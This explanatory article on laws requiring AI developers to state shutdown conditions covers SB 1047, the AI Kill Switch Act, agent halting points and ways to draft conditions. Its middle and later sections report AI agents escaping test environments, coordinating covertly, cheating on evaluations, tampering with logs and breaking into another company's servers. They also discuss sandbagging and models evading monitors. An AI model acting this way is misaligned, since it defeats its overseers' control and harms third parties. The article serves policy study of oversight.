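# Requiring AI developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down

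## What the requirement asks of a developer

Some lawmakers want the companies that build the most capable AI models to state in writing, before they train a model, when they would shut it down completely. The clearest version of this requirement is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt a "safety and security protocol", a written plan for managing a model's risks throughout its life. Under proposed section 22603(a)(3)(H), the plan had to include a passage that "describes in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Legislators and officials returned to the subject in 2026, and several of their proposals resemble SB 1047's shutdown clause but don't repeat it.

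A shutdown condition is a stated event, measurement or finding that would lead the developer to shut the model down. Examples could include a test score above a certain level or the theft of the model by a foreign intelligence service, though SB 1047 gave no examples. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, developers could decide how to implement their protocols, including how to perform a full shutdown.

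A developer had to make sure that its staff carried out the protocol as written, including its shutdown conditions, and to name senior people responsible for that. The state attorney general could sue over a breach, but a developer could be fined only if the breach had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for a model at the very bottom of the bill's range. If a developer didn't shut a model down when one of its own conditions was met, and no harm or imminent risk resulted, it would have risked an injunction but probably no fine.

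### How a model runs

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised processors, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The trained weights are stored in a very large file, which does nothing by itself. Somebody has to load the weights onto processors and compute an output from an input, a step engineers call inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this.

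Shutting a model down is different from destroying it. SB 1047 concerned only ending a model's operation. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would even require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and the telemetry (the system's operating records), presumably so that investigators can examine them.

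Most users never hold the model's weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends a request over the internet, and servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company run the model and return an answer. Many copies of the weights run at once to keep up with demand. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on the answers, for instance by running code, sending messages or placing orders. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) pointed out that the agent's program and the model ordinarily run on different firms' servers, so switching off one can leave the other running.

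Developers also make variants. They fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on additional data, or they connect it to other software. The California Legislature called the results "covered model derivatives" and counted four kinds:

- an exact copy;
- a copy that someone has modified by means other than fine-tuning;
- a fine-tuned copy, up to a set amount of computing power;
- a copy combined with other software.

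Read literally, the final text covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude most everyday variants from that category. This may have been a drafting slip, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described a June draft with no such cost test. A court could perhaps have treated the cheaper variants as copies "combined with other software", since almost every model in service runs inside a larger program. But a developer would still have been unsure whether its full shutdown had to include them.

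### Four duties behind one phrase

Politicians and reporters usually call all of this a "kill switch". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers who want such switches have left it unclear who triggers a shutdown, what gets shut down and when a shutdown is justified. Part of the problem is that the term covers at least four duties, and a law can impose any one of them without the others.

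Shutdown capability is the technical and organisational means to carry out a full shutdown promptly. SB 1047 required developers to have it. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, once that customer was renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act divides the capability into four actions: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down.

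The developer must commit in writing to the conditions under which it would shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require this commitment.

**Obeying an order.** A shutdown order is an instruction from a public authority or a court to stop or restrict a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue one, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying it. Perez considers it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. SB 1047 gave no official a comparable power. The attorney general would have had to go to court. The June draft listed a full shutdown and deletion of the weights among the orders a judge could issue, but the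 final text mentioned only injunctions and other relief in general terms.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out a shutdown order. The department must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. SB 1047 provided for a yearly outside audit of general compliance, but no specific check that a shutdown had taken place.

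The duty to state conditions is the least familiar of these, and it depends heavily on the others. Stating a condition does little good if the developer cannot stop the model once the condition is met. If nobody outside can check, a developer can claim to have honoured its condition and keep running the model. And if no authority can order a stop, a shutdown depends on the developer's willingness to admit that the condition has been met.

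Orders, by contrast, do not need stated conditions. In June 2026 the U.S. government issued an export-control directive that led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from all users. The directive cited a way around the models' safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed that the facts justified the directive. Conditions filed in advance would not have settled the dispute, but both sides could have argued over the same text.

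### What SB 1047 would have required

Proposed section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of all of the following: the training of a covered model, a covered model that the developer controls, and every derivative that the developer controls. The June draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, had "any" instead of "all". Under that wording, a developer could arguably have halted a single training run, left the finished model serving customers, and called the result a full shutdown.

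The word "controlled" limits the duty. If a developer publishes a model's weights, copies that other people download fall outside the definition. The committee promised open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

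The bill would have covered few models. Until 2027, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The smallest machine that met the bill's definition of a computing cluster, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would need between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. If the price of computing fell below one dollar per 10^18 operations, a developer could pass the computing threshold and still fall outside the bill because the run had cost too little. From 2027 a state agency could revise the computing threshold, while the dollar threshold would change only with inflation. Fine-tuning could also create a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

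The developer had to have its protocol in place before initial training began, when nobody could know exactly what the model would be able to do. The bill dealt with this by requiring the developer to review the protocol every year in light of changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice, and to amend it if necessary. The protocol also had to set out the procedure for amending it. A developer could therefore have loosened a condition it had come to regret, so long as it followed that procedure and still met the bill's general duty of reasonable care. This flexibility is hard to avoid if the protocol must be written before training, but it made the advance commitment weaker than it sounds.

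Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks on how they assess catastrophic risk and manage safety incidents, but has no counterpart to the shutdown clause. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes SB 53 as a compromise, with transparency in place of regulatory control.

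### Who would write the conditions

Newsom reopened the question in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that his executive order asked experts whether state law should require a kill switch, with independent checks that it works. The order did not itself require one. With a federal bill already pending, there are now three broad designs for deciding when a model must stop, which differ in who writes the conditions.

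SB 1047 left developers to write their own shutdown conditions. They know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from strict conditions. The U.S. Senate's pending *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in June, applies a similar idea to a government user. It would bar officials from approving a high-consequence use of AI until the Department of Defense had clear procedures for operators to deactivate, override or terminate the system's functions, along with "the circumstances requiring such actions". The duty falls on the department and covers a particular application rather than a model and all its derivatives. Of the current federal bills discussed here, this one is still the closest to the California clause.

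A legislature can instead put the list into the statute. The AI Kill Switch Act does this through its definition of a "covered incident", which has four parts:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
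- loss of control, which the bill describes as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These are conditions for a shutdown order. When a covered incident occurs, the company must report it within 15 days, but it does not have to stop the model until the Secretary orders it to. The order may require only a partial measure, such as suspending some users.

The federal bill is also narrower than SB 1047 in that it applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training and had no revenue test. The federal bill's list also leaves out anything that happens during structured testing. In the week the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anadolu Agency noted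 that this incident, though an obvious warning, would not necessarily have triggered the proposed law.

In the remaining design, a regulator sets the conditions by rule, which should make them easier to revise than if they were in a statute. The AI Kill Switch Act partly takes this approach. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules on shutdown capability within 90 days and again each year, and to consider a graduated scheme for when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident.

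California's experts, who reported in November, take a similar position. Newsom's announcement, published by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes that the state rather than companies set baseline safety standards, and that developers prepare verified protocols for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate stop in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that such an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of loss of human control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists recommendations that include a duty on developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, but not a duty to state when they would do so.

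As of early December 2026, neither Perez nor later news reports have identified a law in force that requires a developer to state the conditions for a full shutdown. Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate policies across the United States, Europe and Asia, and found a binding stop requirement of any kind in only seven. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March, perhaps comes closest to setting such a condition. It requires developers and providers to take technical measures to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Chinese rules on human-like AI services, in force since July, require providers to set security requirements in advance for ending a service, but these concern how to end it more than when.

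None of the American proposals is law yet. The AI Kill Switch Act had only reached a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in October. California's recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

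## What a full shutdown has to stop

A model by itself only produces output. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email outputs a request, and the email goes out only when the agent's program, which holds the account password, acts on that request. Anyone who wants to halt a running agent therefore has to choose where to act, and Perez lists six places: the model's output, the program's interfaces to tools and services, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different parties control these places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

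Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One morning the agent has sent one payment, scheduled another at the bank for the afternoon, and just received the model's instruction to make a third. The wholesaler then learns that something is wrong with the model.

### Six places to halt an agent

The company that provides the model can refuse to generate more output. The agent then gets no new instructions, but its program still holds the instruction for the third payment and may carry it out. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced this kind of halt, called Control Room, for its own research. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an identity number, and that the software running the model checks with a central service whether the job may continue before generating anything. Once a job is ordered to end, the model can produce output for it for at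 most another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Even so, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running after it loses access to the model.

The wholesaler controls the program's connections to outside services, so it can revoke access to the bank account and make the third payment fail. But the program may try again or find another way to pay, such as a company card it can still use. The afternoon payment is already with the bank and no longer depends on the program.

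The wholesaler runs the program on its own server and can shut that server down. If it rented the server from a cloud company, that company could shut it down too. This would stop the program on that server, but the model would remain available to everyone else, and a person or an automatic restart routine could start the program again on another machine.

The model's provider usually decides whether to take down the servers that run it. Doing so cuts off all the customers who rely on those servers at once, including those who have had no trouble with the model. It does not stop the wholesaler's program or cancel any instructions the program has already passed to its tools.

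Control over the processors is mostly theoretical so far. Export controls restrict who can acquire advanced chips, but not what the owner runs on them. Some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. Perez points out that a model would then stop by default unless somebody approved its continuing, though somebody would still have to decide on good evidence whether to renew. In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in the hardware. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho worried that safety work in software assumes people can switch the models off.

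The data centre or the electricity company can cut the power, but this stops only the equipment on that supply. A copy of the model in another building keeps running. Cutting the power may also destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators would need to work out what happened.

Perez doesn't consider the six a complete list. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Someone could also have intervened by closing that channel, which would have left each agent running but might have kept them from working together. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey covers such a channel, and none of those in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

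### What no halt can undo

Stopping the agent doesn't bring back the wholesaler's first payment, which has already gone out. It also doesn't undo messages, orders, calendar entries or changed records, including records in the wholesaler's own systems. To reverse these effects, whoever runs the affected system has to act separately. For example, a bank has to recall the money, or a database administrator has to restore an old copy. A message can't be usefully recalled once someone has read it.

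Somebody can still cancel pending actions. The bank will make the afternoon payment unless the wholesaler tells it not to. A developer that has stopped its model may not know the payment exists.

The damage can also continue after a shutdown. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent in charge of energy allocation diverts electricity to its own computing and disables the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover after the agent is halted.

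Perez therefore wants the law to limit what an agent can do irreversibly. Specified actions would take final effect only after a delay. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. Perez would confine this to actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where no agent can reach them. These precautions seem sensible, but most of them must be taken by banks, database operators and customers, so a developer cannot supply them by writing a good shutdown condition.

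### A shutdown from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the wholesaler's model has to carry out a full shutdown. The developer offers the model to the public through its own service, and two cloud companies offer it as well. The first rents machines to the developer, which runs the model on them. The second holds a copy of the weights and runs the model itself. The developer's researchers use the model to write code and run experiments, often overnight, and a further training run is under way. The wholesaler has fine-tuned its own version through the second cloud company and runs its agents on a server in its office.

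To end all operation of this model, somebody has to stop:

- the training run, and any fine-tuning that customers have started;
- the developer's research jobs, including unattended ones;
- the developer's public service;
- the services at both cloud companies;
- the wholesaler's fine-tuned version, and every other customer's;
- the agents' programs, their access to accounts, and their scheduled jobs.

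Strictly, the agents' programs aren't part of the model, so a developer could say it had shut the model down while leaving them running. The wholesaler would probably not accept that claim while payments were still going out.

Just drawing up such a list takes preparation. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with AI models already in service, advised developers to keep records of who has access to a model, how they access it, where it runs, and whether any other company has full access. Even within one company, a single switch is unlikely to cover everything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and sets different controls for each stage. Control Room covers the research systems, and Raj reports that the company takes down its public models by other means.

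Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act lays down an order for these steps. For the wholesaler's case, a reasonable one would be:

1. The developer sends an order to its staff, both cloud companies and its customers, in a form that they can authenticate. It contacts customers with safety-critical services first, so that they can switch to a backup.
2. Each party copies its logs, job queues and records of instructions already issued to storage that the agents cannot reach.
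3. The wholesaler revokes its agents' access to the bank and to other tools that change things.
4. The developer and both cloud companies stop the model's output at the same moment, in all versions. The developer halts training too.
5. The wholesaler shuts down the agents' programs and turns off automatic restarts.
6. The wholesaler cancels the afternoon payment and goes through what the agents have already done.
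7. Every party confirms that it has finished, and the developer locks away the weights.

A stop order needs authentication because an impostor can also issue one. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. The halt in step 4 has to happen at both cloud companies at once because a program that loses access to the model at one may switch to the other.

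The wholesaler cuts off the tools before stopping the model because a program left without its model may still carry out the instructions it holds. This order suits a faulty model. But if the model were trying to avoid being stopped, the first three steps would give it a warning and extra time, so the developer should cut the output first, even if that leaves more to clean up afterward.

The AI Kill Switch Act lists the weights and the telemetry as things to be kept. In this example the list should also include the wholesaler's fine-tuned version, the safeguard settings, and a record of every job the agents had started but not finished. Cutting the power should come last, if at all. The drawback of keeping the weights is that someone can steal them or restart the model. The Act would also require the company to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might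 affect them. The wholesaler needs that notice to cancel anything in time.

### What the developer controls

Apart from training, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered only what the developer controlled. The training run, the research jobs, the public service and the machines at the first cloud company would clearly have been included.

The second cloud company is a harder case because the bill did not define "controlled". If the contract lets the developer withdraw the model at any time, a court would probably find that the developer controls that copy, but probably not if the developer can only ask for it to be withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers require any partner with access to the weights to comply with their decisions to restrict or withdraw a model. Under SB 1047, though, a weaker contract might have narrowed the developer's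 duty, which would have given developers an odd incentive to negotiate for less control.

The wholesaler's fine-tuned version raises the same question of control, and SB 1047 may not have covered inexpensive fine-tuned copies at all. It almost certainly wouldn't have covered the agents' programs, because they run on the wholesaler's server and call the model over the internet, and the bill placed no shutdown duty on ordinary business customers. Nobody would have been required to carry out steps 3, 5 and 6. Perez points out more generally that the bill's definition, though broader than anything in force, didn't extend to the places where a deployed system acts.

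A full shutdown under the bill would also not have covered a new model trained on the old one's outputs, since all four kinds of derivative in the bill were copies. That gap matters a good deal if the developer shut the old model down for a fault that the new one could have picked up from those outputs.

According to the Future of Life Institute's short guide *SB 1047*, the bill's definition of a full shutdown didn't cover downloaded copies, and this exempted most open-source models. A developer can't stop a copy on someone else's machine, so it's hard to see what else the legislature could have done, other than forbid developers to publish weights.

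A developer's full shutdown would not stop a stolen copy of its model. SB 1047 listed the theft or escape of a model's weights among the safety incidents that a developer had to report. But if a developer had made theft a condition for full shutdown, its own researchers and customers would have lost the model while the thief kept it. There may still be good reasons to shut down after a theft, for example if the intruder is still inside the developer's systems, but doing so wouldn't end the danger from the stolen copy. O'Brien and colleagues looked to the large cloud companies for help, since most large-scale use of AI models runs on their machines. SB 1047's separate duty on operators of computing clusters might have helped if somebody had found the copy and the thief had rented enough computing power from one of those operators.

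### Measures short of a full shutdown

Most problems with a model don't call for a full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues list steps that developers can combine, ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a shorter list. It would require companies to maintain the capability to take some of these measures, but would only require the Department of Homeland Security to consider others when writing its rules.

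| Type of measure | O'Brien and colleagues | AI Kill Switch Act | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain users, or serve only an approved list | Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | The model, for everyone else |
| Limit volume | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Slow inference; reduce user access or computing power | Everything, at a lower rate |
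| Restrict abilities | Filter outputs, prevent fine-tuning, limit how far the model acts by itself | Disable or restrict a capability | The model's other functions |
| Restrict uses | Bar high-stakes applications; limit access to tools | No separate measure | Permitted uses |
| Substitute something else | Fall back on an older model, ordinary software or people | Move to a backup or an earlier version | The customer's service |
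| Stop the model | Withdraw it from the market, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Stop inference, end user access, suspend or shut down | Possibly training and the developer's own research |

The last row shows how loosely people use the word "shutdown". Withdrawing a model from the market leaves the developer free to use it internally. Cutting the power affects only one site. Destroying the model goes further than a full shutdown, and doing so under an emergency order would break the AI Kill Switch Act's rule on preserving weights. The Act doesn't define "shut down", and none of its measures mentions training, so it is unclear whether an order to shut down the wholesaler's model would end the training run.

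Partial measures disrupt customers less than a full shutdown, but they can fail when the fault lies in the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented incident in which a model intercepts requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power, and users start getting irrelevant answers. Once more than 3 percent of answers are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers, but those customers still get irrelevant answers to about 15 percent of their requests. The security team then shuts the whole model down while the chief executive is asleep. Afterwards, the developer cancels its planned fine-tuning and won't bring back an earlier model until it knows whether that model might do the same.

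### Why a condition must name its measure

A shutdown condition should specify the response as well as the evidence that triggers it, because developers have so many measures to choose from. Suppose a developer writes that it will "act" if someone uses its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It could close one account or end all operation of the model, and either way claim to have kept its word. O'Brien and colleagues use the same example but specify the response: the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to approved safety-critical users, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. That response is only partial, though many people might assume such a threat would lead to a full shutdown.

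The clause in SB 1047 avoided this ambiguity by covering only full shutdown. A developer could have reserved full shutdown for a few extreme events, and would not have had to list the events that would lead to lesser measures.

OpenAI has adopted a rule for its internal work that is more complete, at least in form, because it specifies the event, the time limit and what stops. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm. The rule is narrow, since the model keeps running everywhere else, but staff would know what to do.

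Without a written measure, staff have to decide during the incident what to stop. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its closed training environment. A monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as admitting to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped." A written measure would have removed the reason for that confusion, though it wouldn't have fixed the automatic stop.

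Calling for a "full shutdown" is not quite specific enough either. As the wholesaler's case shows, the condition or a plan attached to it should also say which companies have to act and whether to cut off the model's output or the agents' tools first. That depends on the danger, so a single plan for all conditions would probably be a mistake.

### What counts as a safe state

The plan must also specify the state the system should end in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state." Perez observes that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one, and that for an agent, what counts as safe depends on where it halted and what people preserved along the way.

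Engineers at a chemical plant decide in advance which valves should be open and which closed in a shutdown. The valves move to those positions when a sensor reading crosses a limit and, in many plants, also when the power fails. Shutting a plant down in the wrong order can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

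For the wholesaler's agents, "safe" could mean that nothing is running, that nothing is pending, or that the wholesaler's books agree with the bank's. Switching the agents off would achieve the first, but the afternoon payment would still be due to go out. The third might require the agents to finish the jobs they have begun, which would keep a suspect model running for longer. These aims conflict, and the Act gives no guidance on which should take priority.

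In a hospital or a waterworks, a safe state would have to account for the people who depend on the system. Perez proposes that such institutions maintain a minimum level of service during an interruption, enough to triage patients or keep the water supply going, with a separate minimum for each sector. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance and write them into their contracts.

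The Act also leaves open who decides that a system has reached a safe state. The provider must build the stop function, and the customer must assign someone to oversee the system. But nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running, and no public authority can use the stop function directly. No rule covers who may restart the system or what evidence they would need.

A developer and its customers could agree on much of this. For the wholesaler, a workable definition of a full shutdown might be that no agent is running or has access to any account, no payment is pending, and an employee has a list of every payment already made. A hospital would need a different definition.

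## How a shutdown condition can be written

A developer that knows what it would stop still has to write down what would make it stop. SB 1047 required only that the protocol describe the conditions "in detail". A usable condition has seven parts:

1. what someone observes, such as a test result, an act by the model or a theft;
2. the threshold, or how much of it is enough;
3. the standard of evidence, or how sure anyone has to be;
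4. the person or body that decides;
5. the time limit for deciding and for stopping;
6. the measure that follows, in this case a full shutdown;
7. the terms on which the model may run again.

Drafters tend to forget some of these. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard of evidence beyond the Secretary's own determination, and no terms for restarting apart from an appeal. Without restart terms, a developer could shut a model down, restart it the next day, and still have met its condition.

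The threshold and the standard of evidence are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer promises a full shutdown if its model can complete more than half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the model completes 43 of the 100 it is tested on. The score is below the limit, but with only 100 tasks the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 53 percent. The model keeps running if a shutdown requires proof that the rate is above half, but the developer has to shut it down if continued operation requires proof that the rate is below half. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts takes the second approach, since a flagged process stops unless staff can confirm that the alarm was false.

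### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test for the wording of these conditions because much of it is on record. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces its origins to May. The company was training and testing models in closed environments, where agents could fetch software packages from a shared store. On 8 May, an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task offline tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. Within days, agents were leaving one another notes in the store. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

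On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the store broke down under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later agents got out again by another route.

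They went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. Between 10 and 13 July they broke in with credentials they had found on the internet, ran their own code on 41 of the company's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

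Two models took part, mainly an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual safeguards, played a smaller part. OpenAI first halted the test. By 23 July staff reported that everything using the research model's family had stopped, and on 25 July the company ended all training and inference of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found another version from the family still running and shut it down. These steps came close to a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it, though only for the research models.

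Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt writes in his summary under the same title (2026) that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

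According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June rests on OpenAI's own report. That account is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized it as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

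### Five kinds of condition

**Dangerous capability.** A developer can tie a full shutdown to a test result, for instance if the model completes more than a set share of hacking tasks. Several companies' policies contain such thresholds. A model can cross one before anyone is hurt, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. But a very capable model may be well behaved and have strong safeguards, so a high score is a better reason to delay a release than to end all operation. SB 1047 allowed for this by requiring the developer's tests to take safeguards into account where appropriate.

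The score may also be wrong. Cheating, as in July, makes a model look better at the set tasks than it is. A model that did badly on purpose would look worse than it is, which is more dangerous because the developer would keep running it. Measuring a capability is also risky. The attack began during a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could really do.

**Resistance and concealment.** If a model interferes with its own shutdown or hides its actions from monitors, the developer has a more direct reason to stop it, even before anyone is hurt, because it may be unable to do so later. Such a condition is hard to define. Read literally, it would cover an agent that deletes a log file to free disk space. The drafter could require intent, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's intentions. The AI Kill Switch Act adds to this difficulty by also counting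 the concealment of an "intention".

A developer's response to such a condition may also hide escape attempts instead of ending them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes two possible results of training a model not to escape. The model may stop trying, or it may try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports of escape attempts either way. The Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in summer 2026, has a clause on deception that covers behaviour outside designed evaluations, so the clause would at least apply to a model that behaves well only in tests.

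**Harm already done.** A shutdown condition can be based on deaths or financial losses, which are much easier to establish than intentions, so it should produce few false alarms. But the shutdown will come too late for the first victims. It may be delayed further because someone has to add up the damage and show that the model caused it, which could take months after a cyberattack. The condition works best for harm that continues or is likely to recur.

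**Theft or escape of the weights.** Investigators can often tell from access records whether someone copied a file, so this is one of the more factual conditions. Its main weakness, as described earlier, is that shutting down the developer's copies does nothing to the stolen one. If the model copied its own weights to an outside machine, however, the developer's remaining copies might do the same, and shutting them down would remove that danger. A good condition would therefore treat theft and escape separately.

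**Failure of safeguards or monitoring.** The developer stops the model after losing the means to control or observe it, whether or not the model has done anything wrong. This condition can be met earlier than the others, and engineers can often confirm it from system records. OpenAI's Control Room follows this principle by refusing all requests if it fails. In the July case, the condition could have applied when the alarm went off on 27 June, or at the latest on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the store.

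The drawback of tying shutdown to safeguard failures is that safeguards fail often, mostly for mundane reasons such as an expired certificate or a full disk. Usually the right response is to pause the affected jobs until the fault is repaired. Full shutdown makes sense only if the failure affects every copy of the model, or if the model caused it. A developer that had promised to shut down after other failures too would have a reason to install fewer monitors, because each one could fail and force a shutdown.

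### Comparing the texts

SB 1047 contained two lists that a developer might have drawn on, though neither was a list of shutdown conditions. The first defined "critical harm", which the bill aimed to prevent. The second defined a "safety incident", which a developer would have had to report to the attorney general.

Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, limits when the government may intervene. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (October 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very large harm from one of three sources. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the wording is close to that of California's SB 53. The California experts' report of November 2026 also proposes an emergency power.

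| Text | What must happen or threaten | Amount of harm | Can it apply before harm? | Did the July 2026 incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, "critical harm" | Mass-casualty weapon, attack on critical infrastructure, serious crime by a lightly supervised model, or comparable harm | Mass casualties; for attacks and crimes, alternatively $500 million | Yes, where there is an "unreasonable risk" | No such harm occurred |
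| SB 1047, "safety incident" | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, critical failure of controls, or unauthorised harmful use | None, but the risk of critical harm must demonstrably rise | Yes | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act, harm clause | Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million | No | Almost certainly not |
| AI Kill Switch Act, other clauses | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment, or loss of control | None | Yes | Disputable |
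| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapon, cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Probably not |
| California experts' report | Catastrophic threat or loss of human control | State law now uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion for catastrophic risk | Yes, on compelling evidence | Possibly |

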